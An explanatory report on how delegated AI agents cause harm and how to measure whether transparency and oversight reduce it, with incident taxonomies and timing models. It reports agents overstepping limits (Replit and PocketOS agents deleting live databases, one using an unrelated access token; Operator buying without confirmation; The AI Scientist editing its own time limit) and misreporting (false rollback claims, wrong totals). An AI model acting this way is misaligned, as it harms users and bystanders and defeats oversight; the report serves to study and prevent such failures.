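# Harms from wrong actions by delegated AI agents, and how to measure whether transparency reduces them

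## What delegated agents do, and what people can see and stop

A delegated agent is an AI system that carries out a task on a person's behalf by taking actions through tools, accounts or software. For example, it might edit code to repair a program, pay for tickets for a trip or reply to emails. Chatbots make mistakes too, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that agents pose a heightened risk because they act autonomously, which gives people less chance to step in before a failure causes harm. Developers usually respond by showing people more of the agent's work or giving them more control over it. Whether either measure reduces harm depends on what happens while the agent carries out the task.

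### From a request to a plan, and from a plan to actions

Suppose a person tells an agent to tidy a team's shared folder and email the result to the colleagues who use it. The folder holds drafts, scanned invoices, a signed contract and two spreadsheets named "budget" and "budget-old". The person hasn't said what counts as tidy or whether the agent may delete anything.

An agent typically works through such a request by running a language model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The agent's software first assembles a prompt containing the person's request, standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, and a description of the available folders and permissions. The model responds with either a message to the person or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a directory.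 If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. It stops when the model produces a message instead of a tool call, and control then returns to the person.

The agent's first tool calls would list the files in the shared folder and open a few. The agent might then plan to group the files by type, remove duplicates, write an index, and send the email. Every tool output goes back into the prompt, so the agent can change its plan if a file won't open or two files look alike.

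Bolin points out that the output of such a system includes the changes its tool calls make to the computer it runs on, as well as its closing message. That message is the agent's self-report, its own description of the finished work, and a person who has read only the self-report has not checked the state of the folder. Codex applies its sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a command can reach, only to its own command-line tool. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits, so an agent whose sandbox confines it to one folder could still use another supplier's tool to email the wrong people.

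In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) call the space between what a person asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". They argue that the person delegates discretion along with the work, because the agent decides how to pursue the goal and then pursues it. Errors can enter at either step. If an agent asked to tidy files plans to delete the older of any two similar ones, the plan is already wrong. If it plans only to move a file but overwrites another with the same name, the error is in the execution. Passi and Singh also describe a real case from the testing of The AI Scientist, a system built by Sakana AI to automate research. When experiments ran past the researchers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster. This report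 counts that as a wrong action, meaning one that departs from what the person asked for, allowed or would have approved, whether or not the final result looks right.

### When a system acts instead of advising

A chatbot that received the same request would reply with suggestions. According to Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* guidance, people can upload files to the AI company Anthropic's chatbot and get answers without anything on their computer changing, but once they give Anthropic's Cowork access to a folder, it can read, write, create and permanently delete the files inside.

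The change reverses what happens by default. An adviser's mistake does harm only if a person acts on it. An agent's mistake does harm unless a person stops it. Let e be the probability that the system errs on some step, f the probability that a person follows a wrong suggestion, and s the probability that a person stops or corrects a wrong action before it takes effect. Then, roughly:

- chance of harm from an adviser = e × f
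- chance of harm from an agent = e × (1 − s)

Now suppose that the person has gone to lunch. Both f and s fall to zero. The adviser becomes harmless, and every one of the agent's errors goes through. (The sketch ignores how large each harm is, and it ignores the adviser that fails to give a warning someone needed.)

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a GPT-4-era OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices only when it is too late for a refund. If the assistant had only suggested the flight, the user could have ignored the suggestion and lost no money.

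An approval prompt makes an agent wait for a person's consent before it takes an action, such as deleting a spreadsheet. For that action, the agent is an adviser again, and the person decides. The risk is then that the person agrees too readily. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

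### Features for seeing and features for stopping

A transparency feature is anything that shows people what an agent plans, does or has done, such as a trace (a step-by-step account of the agent's actions). An oversight feature is anything that lets people act on what they see, such as a pause button. Products often combine the two. In Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, permission settings make the agent show its plan and wait for approval before it does anything significant. The displayed plan is a transparency feature, and the enforced wait is an oversight feature. Researchers have to test the two separately to measure their effects, because if a trial introduces both at once, they cannot tell which one prevented a mistake.

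Passi and Singh divide oversight by when it happens, and their division fits the folder task well.

They call the stage before execution "steering". The person can limit the agent to one folder, forbid deletion, or read the plan and strike out "remove duplicates". A default may need to be stated explicitly at this stage. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* announcement, the agent can delete local files if a person instructs it to, and readers can disagree about whether "tidy the folder" is such an instruction.

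During execution, the person can watch the trace as files move, answer approval prompts and press pause. Approval prompts belong to this stage because they appear during the task, though each comes before the action that needs approval.

After the agent acts, the person can read its self-report, check a log of its actions and use an undo function. Undo may restore a deleted spreadsheet, but it can't make a colleague forget an email. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommend that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. They also recommend giving the user a ledger of the agent's actions, and warn against just asking the agent to justify itself later, because it is likely to confabulate. The software can record a deletion in the ledger even if the model omits it from its self-report.

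### What automation does to the person who supervises

Engineers faced the problem of supervising automatic systems long before language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants, with examples from flight decks, where a computer handled normal running and a human operator stood by for the abnormal. She argued that automating the routine part of a job removes the practice operators need for the rest of it. Their manual skills deteriorate without use, and so does their knowledge of how the process behaves, because people retrieve efficiently only what they retrieve often. Operators also need time to get a sense of what the process is currently doing. In manually run plants, they might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. An operator who has to take over suddenly has had no such preparation, and needs more skill than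 usual because the process is misbehaving.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

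In the folder task, for example, a person who used to file everything by hand knows that the auditors still work from "budget-old". After half a year of delegating the job, the same person may see only an old file with a redundant name. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents at length, and point to experienced developers who treat a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. The evidence for agents is still thin, and part of it consists of users describing their own wandering attention. The record for automation in general is longer but not much more systematic. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used published and reported cases to show that the ironies had persisted despite large gains in speed and reliability, but this method cannot establish how common they are. Bainbridge's hard cases include processes that nobody can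 simply switch off, such as an aircraft in the air, whereas the folder task can be stopped safely if someone halts the agent before the deletion.

### Automation bias, and two meanings of commission and omission

*Automation Bias*, a study of airline cockpits by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues, describes a related failure among people who work with automated aids. It defines automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) quotes the full definition, which includes two errors. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it, and a commission error when they inappropriately follow the aid's directive.

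*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Mosier, describes an experiment in which eighty students flew simulated flights. They tracked a target, watched gauges and pressed buttons as they passed points on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

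Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted the directives. Naive faith in the aid does not explain these errors, because the students underestimated its reliability, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was usually right. The total score alone would therefore show an improvement and hide the new errors that came with the aid.

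The participants were students using a simulator, and the aid never pressed a button itself, so the numbers do not carry over to agents. Something similar appears with newer decision software. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach had 260 people choose job applicants with the help of algorithmic scores, and some of these people received biased scores. They changed the scores more often, but about 60% did not notice the bias even when asked about it directly.

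"Omission" and "commission" also describe failures of the agent. In research on automation, a "commission error" is the supervising person's mistake, but in a list of agent failures it may well be the agent's. Using four separate names, one for each type of error by the supervisor and by the agent, avoids the confusion.

| Error | Meaning | In the folder task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commission error | The agent does something it should not have done | The agent deletes "budget-old", which the auditors still use |
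| Agent omission error | The agent fails to do something it should have done, or does it too late to be of use | The email goes out after the meeting for which the team needed it |
| Overseer commission error | A person follows or approves a wrong output because the system proposed it | The person approves a plan that lists the deletion |
| Overseer omission error | A person misses a problem because the system did not flag it | The self-report leaves out the deletion and the person never opens the folder |

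An agent and its overseer can make different kinds of error. The deletion is an agent commission error in both of the last two rows, but the person mistakenly consents to it in one and says nothing in the other. More approval prompts might help when the person would otherwise say nothing, yet do nothing to prevent mistaken consent.

### Why seeing is not yet preventing

Passi and Singh did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose members test how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. They say effective oversight requires four things: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, they argue, because a pause button is useless to someone who cannot work out what the agent has been doing or when to press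 it.

One of their cases shows how much observers need to know to catch an agent's error. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and the agent passed. The team found the fault only by reviewing the agent's steps, and they had to know how their field calculates such an average to recognise it.

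A complete record can also be of little use to someone checking agents' reasoning if it is too long. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The raw log contained all of their reasoning, but it ran to 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper.

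In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. They suggest this is because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. Their evidence is qualitative and does not measure how much harm an agent would avoid if all four conditions held. It does explain how a transparency feature can work as its designers intended without preventing any harm. Suppose the trace of the folder task displays the line "delete budget-old". The agent may carry out the deletion in less than a second. To stop it in time, the person has to be looking at the trace, know that the auditors use the file, and have a stop control that works on a deletion already in the queue.

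## How to classify a wrong action and the harm it causes

If the agent in the folder task deletes "budget-old", one colleague might call the incident a bad plan, another a missing approval prompt and a third a lost file. All three may be right, but a team that switches between such descriptions cannot count its incidents or tell whether a new trace has made them rarer. The team can compare incidents if it asks the same five questions about each one, in the same order.

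1. What did the agent do, or fail to do? Name the action itself ("deleted budget-old") and say whether it was an agent commission error or an agent omission error. If the agent took several wrong actions, give each its own entry.
2. Was it within what the person had delegated? Compare the action with the person's instructions, with anything the person approved along the way, and with the permissions the agent held. These can disagree.
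3. Could anyone see it, and when? Note the earliest moment at which a person could have noticed, where they would have had to look, and whether they still had time to act.
4. Whom did it harm? The answer may be the user, the user's organisation, an outsider, several of these or nobody.
5. Could anyone undo it? Record what people actually restored and what that cost them, whatever the agent said was possible.

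The questions build on a taxonomy in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends that evaluators ask, for each kind of failure, whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone it, and who else it harmed. This advice assumes the failure is already known, but an investigator who starts from a complaint must first work out what the agent did and whether anyone had asked for it.

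### The 695 incidents behind the taxonomy

Wang and colleagues searched two public collections of reported AI incidents, the AIAAIC Repository (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505 records), for the names of agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". The search returned 979 records, or 950 after removing duplicates. They checked these against the linked news reports and excluded 255, leaving 695. Of the excluded records, 135 did not concern an agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 described a failure that did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

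Wang and colleagues screened 280 of the 2,775 records their search had not retrieved and found 23 that belonged in the corpus. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, a third as many as the corpus contains. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so these omissions affect the counts more than the categories.

To develop the categories, two of the researchers described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar descriptions. After more than sixteen rounds of revision with their colleagues, they had twelve "failure modes". The same two then coded 139 incidents independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

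κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of incidents on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters for rare categories, because two coders who each apply a label to a random 10% of incidents will agree on 82% of them, mostly because both leave the label off. If two coders who apply the label at that rate agree on 96% of incidents, kappa is 0.78. Wang and colleagues obtained kappas from 0.74 to 0.93 for the twelve modes.

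That is good agreement, but the coders had helped write the definitions they applied. Some of the values are also based on few positive cases. For example, a mode with 42 incidents in the whole corpus would appear only about eight times in a typical sample of 139. A company that adopts the scheme should therefore test agreement among its own staff.

The table lists all twelve modes. "High autonomy" means that the agent took the lead while the user only delegated, approved or observed. This was the case in 242 incidents. In the other 453, the user took part in each step, as in a conversation with a chatbot.

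| Failure mode | Incidents | High autonomy | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | 261 | 91 | The agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated |
| Unclear provenance | 224 | 40 | People cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people |
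| Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it is acting |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 36 | The user cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 54 | The failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop it taking effect |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 13 | Over repeated use, the agent departs from its role or from what the user wants |
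| Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 54 | 5 | Users come to depend on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they used to manage |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 | Permission given for one purpose extends to other activities |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, and does not regain control |
| No effective repair | 42 | 20 | The people affected cannot undo the action or obtain a remedy |
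| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | The user cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next |

An incident can involve more than one mode, so the counts add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 per incident. *Boundary violation* helps with the question of delegation, *limited visibility* with whether anyone could see the action, and *no effective repair* with whether anyone could undo it. No mode identifies the victim, and Wang and colleagues propose adding a "stakeholder dimension" to the taxonomy.

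The table counts reported incidents, so it doesn't reliably show which failures are most common in use. Nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out in the period that produced these incidents, so the counts can't be converted into rates. The counts also depend on publicity. If journalists heard of one in ten deleted databases and one in ten thousand stalled errands, fifty reports of each would represent 500 deletions and 500,000 stalls. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their sources may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism. The corpus also rarely includes failures that organisations catch internally, so nobody can use it to calculate a catch rate.

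The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones come from the later years. Any difference between the two levels of autonomy may therefore partly reflect newer products or changing news interest.

### Replit: forbidden by instruction, allowed by permission

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, and that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

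Lemkin's instructions had clearly excluded the deletion. According to SaaStr, the software business community he founded, they included eleven warnings in capital letters. But the agent also had direct access to the production database, which held live business data. SaaStr says its team had never imagined that the app's preview and development versions would share a database. The second question therefore has two answers here, because the instructions forbade the deletion but the permissions allowed it. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request that the agent weighs against others, so the agent can still violate it.

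The agent then told Lemkin that rolling back the database would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. That false statement needs its own entry, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. Fortune also quotes the agent's apology, in which it claimed to have panicked when it saw empty query results. An investigator should not record this self-report as the cause.

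Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases addresses the deletion most directly, since it would protect live data even from an agent that ignored a freeze. Lemkin was also to receive compensation, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

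### Operator: a purchase nobody was watching

Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered (*I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life*, 2025). It found some for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to the delivery service Instacart, chose eggs at $13.19 and bought them with his saved card. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43.

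Fowler had given Operator permission to fill a basket but not to pay, so the purchase fell outside what he had delegated. It also broke OpenAI's rule that Operator must ask for confirmation before buying anything. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was investigating why it "occasionally" failed to send confirmations. AARP later reported that ChatGPT's agent mode would ask permission before purchases. OpenAI had said the same of Operator, so only testing can show whether agent mode reliably asks.

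Fowler could have watched the purchase in Operator's browser window, but he had walked away from his computer and learned of it from his credit card app. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the wrong total, $19.68. In another task, Operator said it had found an internet plan for $13 a month, but Fowler looked at the page in the same window and saw that it offered $13 off his current bill. An answer to the third question should therefore include both what the screen displayed and whether the person was looking.

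The harm was small and fell on the user. The eggs arrived, and Fowler mentions no refund.

### Cowork: an approval that did not cover the deletion

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked for permission to delete "temporary Microsoft Office files", and he agreed. It then deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number of photographs at more than 15,000.

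Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, quotes a message in which the agent told Davidov that its script had run a deletion command on a folder it had assumed was empty. If that is right, the agent did something Davidov had not approved, and a log that recorded only "user approved deletion" would wrongly place the loss within the delegation. Davidov also made an overseer commission error if the prompt listed the photo folder, because he then approved a wrong action. If it mentioned only temporary files, he made no such error, since he had no sign that anything was wrong.

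Wang and colleagues classify the incident as limited visibility because the user could not see which files the agent was removing. The command also bypassed the computer's trash folder. Davidov recovered the photographs only after Apple's support staff told him how to restore an earlier iCloud backup. The deletion was therefore reversible, but through Apple's service rather than an undo function in Cowork.

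Landymore quotes no reply from Anthropic. The story is based on Davidov's posts and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes it as an allegation.

### Kiro: a dispute about what went wrong

In December 2025 a service run by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, went offline in mainland China. The *Financial Times* attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the newspaper's unnamed sources, who said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

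Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

Amazon's explanation answers only part of the second question. A misconfigured role explains how the agent could delete the environment, but not why deletion seemed a suitable repair or whether the engineer would have approved it. Amazon argues that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. This is true of the excessive permissions, but a person with the same role might not have made the same choice. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, distinguishes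 between the tasks people authorise, the operations agents choose, and the outcomes that cause harm. On his reading, Amazon's engineers authorised help with coding, but nobody authorised the judgement that deleting a production environment was the right fix.

Some details are disputed. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro bypassed a required two-person sign-off, but The Decoder reports that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incident, in which case the agent may have had no such check to bypass. Wang and colleagues also say the outage was at least the second of its kind within months. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", although The Decoder also reports a narrower statement from Amazon that a second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". An incident record should include both versions of such disputes, because choosing one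 would settle the question of delegation without evidence.

Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption. That is weak evidence of how much harm it caused, since a customer who could not open a spending report might have just tried again the next day.

| Question | Replit | Operator | Cowork | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Deleted a live database, then wrongly said rollback would fail | Bought eggs, then reported the wrong price | Deleted a folder of photographs | Reportedly deleted and recreated a cloud environment |
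| Had the person delegated it? | No, though permissions allowed it | No, though it had access to a saved card | No, on the user's account; he approved a different deletion | Disputed, though permissions allowed it |
| Could anyone see it? | The user learned of it afterwards | In the browser window, but the user was away | The user learned of it afterwards | The outage was visible; whether anyone watched the action is unclear |
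| Whom did it harm? | The user and his company | The user | The user's wife | AWS, and possibly its customers |
| Could anyone undo it? | Yes, the user recovered the data | No refund reported | Yes, from a cloud backup | AWS restored the service, but not the lost hours |

### When the victim is not the user

Davidov gave the instruction, but the photographs were his wife's. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which the victim had no connection with the agent or its user, and no control over either. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list while testing what it could do. When the user asked it to reverse this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place.

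Outsiders may not know whom to contact. Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the victim sees the messages or network traffic an agent produces, while the company hosting the agent's language model holds the logs that link the model's activity to a customer account. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but could not tell from the traffic who was responsible. That became clear only when its investigation connected with a separate one at OpenAI.

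Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then asking the model's host to search its logs for the phrase. Without some such way to trace an agent, outsiders' complaints will often fail to reach the organisation that deployed it. An organisation that logs only its own users' complaints will therefore tend to underestimate harm to outsiders.

### Tasks left undone and actions that come too late

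Fowler's article became known for Operator's unauthorised purchase of eggs, but it also mentions that Operator failed to find useful web research and to negotiate with a live customer service agent. These failures are agent omission errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, which is based on the same article, describes only the purchase.

Operator also caused delays. It stopped thirty seconds into its search for a cheaper internet plan because it needed Fowler to log in, and he counted such constant pauses among its biggest limitations. A pause like this matters little if the user is at the screen, but it delays the task until morning if the user has left for the day. Other agents have this problem too. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists failed tasks, slow responses and excessive requests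 for confirmation among users' complaints.

Omissions can be far more serious. Wang and colleagues include the 2016 death of a Tesla driver whose car, with the Autopilot driving system engaged, failed to stop and drove under a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. Wang and colleagues classify the case under dependency, because months of successful use had encouraged the driver to stop supervising. That category describes the driver's behaviour, so an investigator also needs a separate entry for the car's failure to stop.

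An omission is harder to record than an act because there is no event to log, so the investigator has to specify what the agent should have done and by when.

Suppose a person asks an agent to watch a shop's website and send an alert when a spare part comes into stock. The part appears at 13:00 and sells out at 14:00, and the agent sends its alert at 14:05. Its log shows a completed task and a message that was accurate when the agent drafted it, so a reviewer would have to check the shop's stock record to find the failure. The size of the harm depends on what the person would have done without the agent. If they would have checked the website themselves while the part was in stock, delegating cost them the chance to buy it, but if they would never have checked, they are no worse off.

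Published incident records are a poor source of cases where an agent failed to act. A deletion has a time, a victim and often a screenshot, but an unsent message may have none of these. The two repositories collect publicly reported harm and controversy, and Wang and colleagues note that unnoticed failures rarely enter them. None of their twelve modes is defined by a task left undone. The size of the resulting gap is unknown because nobody has a complete list of omissions to compare with the records.

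Counting only an agent's commission errors can distort a test of oversight. For example, an approval prompt might hold every action until the user answers, while the user is away all afternoon. Because the agent deletes and buys nothing, the study would record no errors, even though the folder is still untidy and the email unsent.

### One deletion, several failures, and the harm that follows

Suppose the agent tidying the folder deletes "budget-old" at 10:00 and leaves the deletion out of its self-report. The person had never said it could delete anything. The next morning an auditor asks for the file. No copy exists, so a colleague spends two hours rebuilding the file from old emails.

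Under the taxonomy, this deletion belongs to at least four categories. It is a boundary violation, because the person had not delegated it. It is a case of limited visibility if the person had no way to tell what the agent had removed. The failure also went undetected until it affected the auditor, and there was no effective repair, because nobody could restore the original. The four labels are useful because each points to a different remedy, but a team that adds them up will report four failures for one wrong action.

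None of the labels says how much anyone lost. Wang and colleagues stress that errors, harms and risks are not interchangeable units. Their own taxonomy sorts breakdowns between people and agents, whereas an earlier scheme by the team behind the AIAAIC Repository sorts the resulting harms into nine types. The same deletion can lead to very different harms:

| Circumstances | Wrong action | Harm |
|---|---|---|
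| No copy exists | Agent deletes "budget-old" | Two hours of a colleague's time and a delayed audit |
| The organisation keeps a nightly backup | Agent deletes "budget-old" | Ten minutes to restore the file |
| The auditor already has a copy | Agent deletes "budget-old" | None |

Different failures can also produce the same harm. If, instead of deleting the file, the agent had moved it to a folder where nobody thought to look, the colleague might have spent the same two hours on it.

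Now suppose the team introduces a daily list of deleted files, and the person notices the loss at 16:00, before the auditor asks. The agent has still made the same mistake, so a count of wrong actions would show no improvement, even though the list gave the colleague time to rebuild the file without delaying the audit. A count of harms alone would make an agent that deletes files without permission look almost safe in a month when every deleted file happened to have a backup.

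The team therefore needs two linked records. The first lists each wrong action, with the answers to the questions about delegation, visibility and reversal. The second lists each harm, with the person who suffered it and the money, time or data lost. Shared reference numbers connect the records, so the team can link one action to several harms or none, and one harm to several causes. In the folder task, the deletion would be one entry in the first record, and the delayed audit and the colleague's two hours would be separate entries in the second.

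## How to tell whether an intervention came too late

In the folder task, a list of deleted files helps the team only if it arrives while somebody can still use it. An intervention, meaning a person's attempt to stop or correct the agent, is late if it takes effect only after the harm has begun or is complete. To identify a late intervention, an investigator needs to know when six events happened in each incident. Suppose the agent moves "budget-old" to a trash folder, which the storage service empties at 18:00.

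| Moment | In the folder task | Where to find the time |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong action begins | 10:00 | The log of the agent's actions |
| Its effect becomes irreversible | 18:00 | The deletion rules of the service that holds the data |
| A person notices | 16:00 | The person's first message or click about the problem |
| The person decides to intervene | 16:10 | The first stop or restore command |
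| The stop takes hold | 16:12, when the service cancels the emptying | The log of the affected service |
| Repair ends | 16:30, when the file is back in its folder | A check of the folder itself |

Let N be the time from the start of the wrong action until someone notices it, D the time from noticing to deciding, S the time from deciding until the stop takes hold, and W the time from the start of the action until its effect becomes irreversible. The intervention can be in time only if

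N + D + S < W

Here the left side is 6 hours 12 minutes and W is 8 hours, so the file survives. If the service emptied the trash at 16:00, the same person acting just as fast would be too late. Even though the file was recovered in time, colleagues may have needed it at noon. The time when repair ended shows how long they went without it.

It is usually hardest to establish when someone noticed the problem, because people can see a problem well before they type anything. An investigator can at least find the earliest and latest times it could have happened. If the person opened the folder at 15:30 without seeing anything wrong and complained at 16:00, they noticed between those times.

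### A database deleted in nine seconds

Jer Crane runs PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car rental firms. He describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how he was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file, which Crane had created for managing web domains, and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted his data. The command deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. Crane says this took nine seconds. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

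Suppose a person looks in on such an agent once every five minutes, and the deletion starts at a random point between two looks. The chance that a look falls within the nine seconds is 9/300, or 3%. That figure assumes the person recognises the mistake and stops it instantly. If doing so takes six seconds, the look has to fall within the first three, and the chance drops to 1%. In general, if looks come every T seconds and the person needs r seconds to recognise the mistake, decide and stop it, the chance of looking early enough is

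(W − r) / T

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. The table applies this to someone who needs two minutes and always recognises the mistake at the first look.

| Time until the effect is irreversible | Looks every five minutes | Looks once a day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| 4 minutes | 40% | 0.1% |
| 1 hour | 100% | 4% |
| 48 hours | 100% | 100% |

Watching the agent continuously would have done little to help Crane. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so an observer would have had to know which volume the string referred to. Once the command had reached Railway, stopping the agent would not necessarily have cancelled it.

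According to Railway's own account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers who deleted a volume through the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. A Railway employee had explained the same difference in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), to another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April. Crane publicly alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so the dashboard's delay would have left him almost the whole 48 hours to undo it. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to its programming interface, which changes W by a factor of about 19,000 without requiring anything more of the person watching.

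The deletion also turned out to be reversible, because Railway kept separate offsite backups for disasters and restored the data from them. An incident record should therefore give two values of W: the deadline that the user could have known about, and the point at which recovery became impossible, if it ever did. Crane had to act on the first. He believed that his newest usable backup was three months old, so he restored it and began rebuilding the missing bookings by hand.

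### Which harms need a check before the action

In the Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a group from companies, universities and civil society organisations proposes a way to decide how closely to monitor an agent. By real-time failure detection they mean automated systems that follow an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or alert a person. They argue that the need for it grows with three things:

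- The stakes of the action. Handling financial data or altering critical code is high-stakes, while writing a biography or scheduling is low-stakes.
- How hard the action is to reverse. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible.
- The agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs more monitoring than one that follows a fixed workflow.

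Because no single control catches everything, the paper recommends checks before actions, during execution and across several steps. It acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with alerts or miss critical failures. Its evidence that detection reduces harm comes from older safety-critical industries, so that claim remains to be tested on agents.

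The categories are a useful starting point, but an organisation has to check them against its own services. Railway's customers could reverse a deletion made on its dashboard but, as far as they knew, not one made through its programming interface. Scheduling changes can also be irreversible, as when the agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list could not restore that person's place. "Real-time" also needs to be defined with a number. An automated monitor can reduce N to a fraction of a second, but if it alerts a person and lets the agent continue, D and S still depend on how fast that person acts. To prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds, the monitor has to hold the command until a person or a program has checked it.

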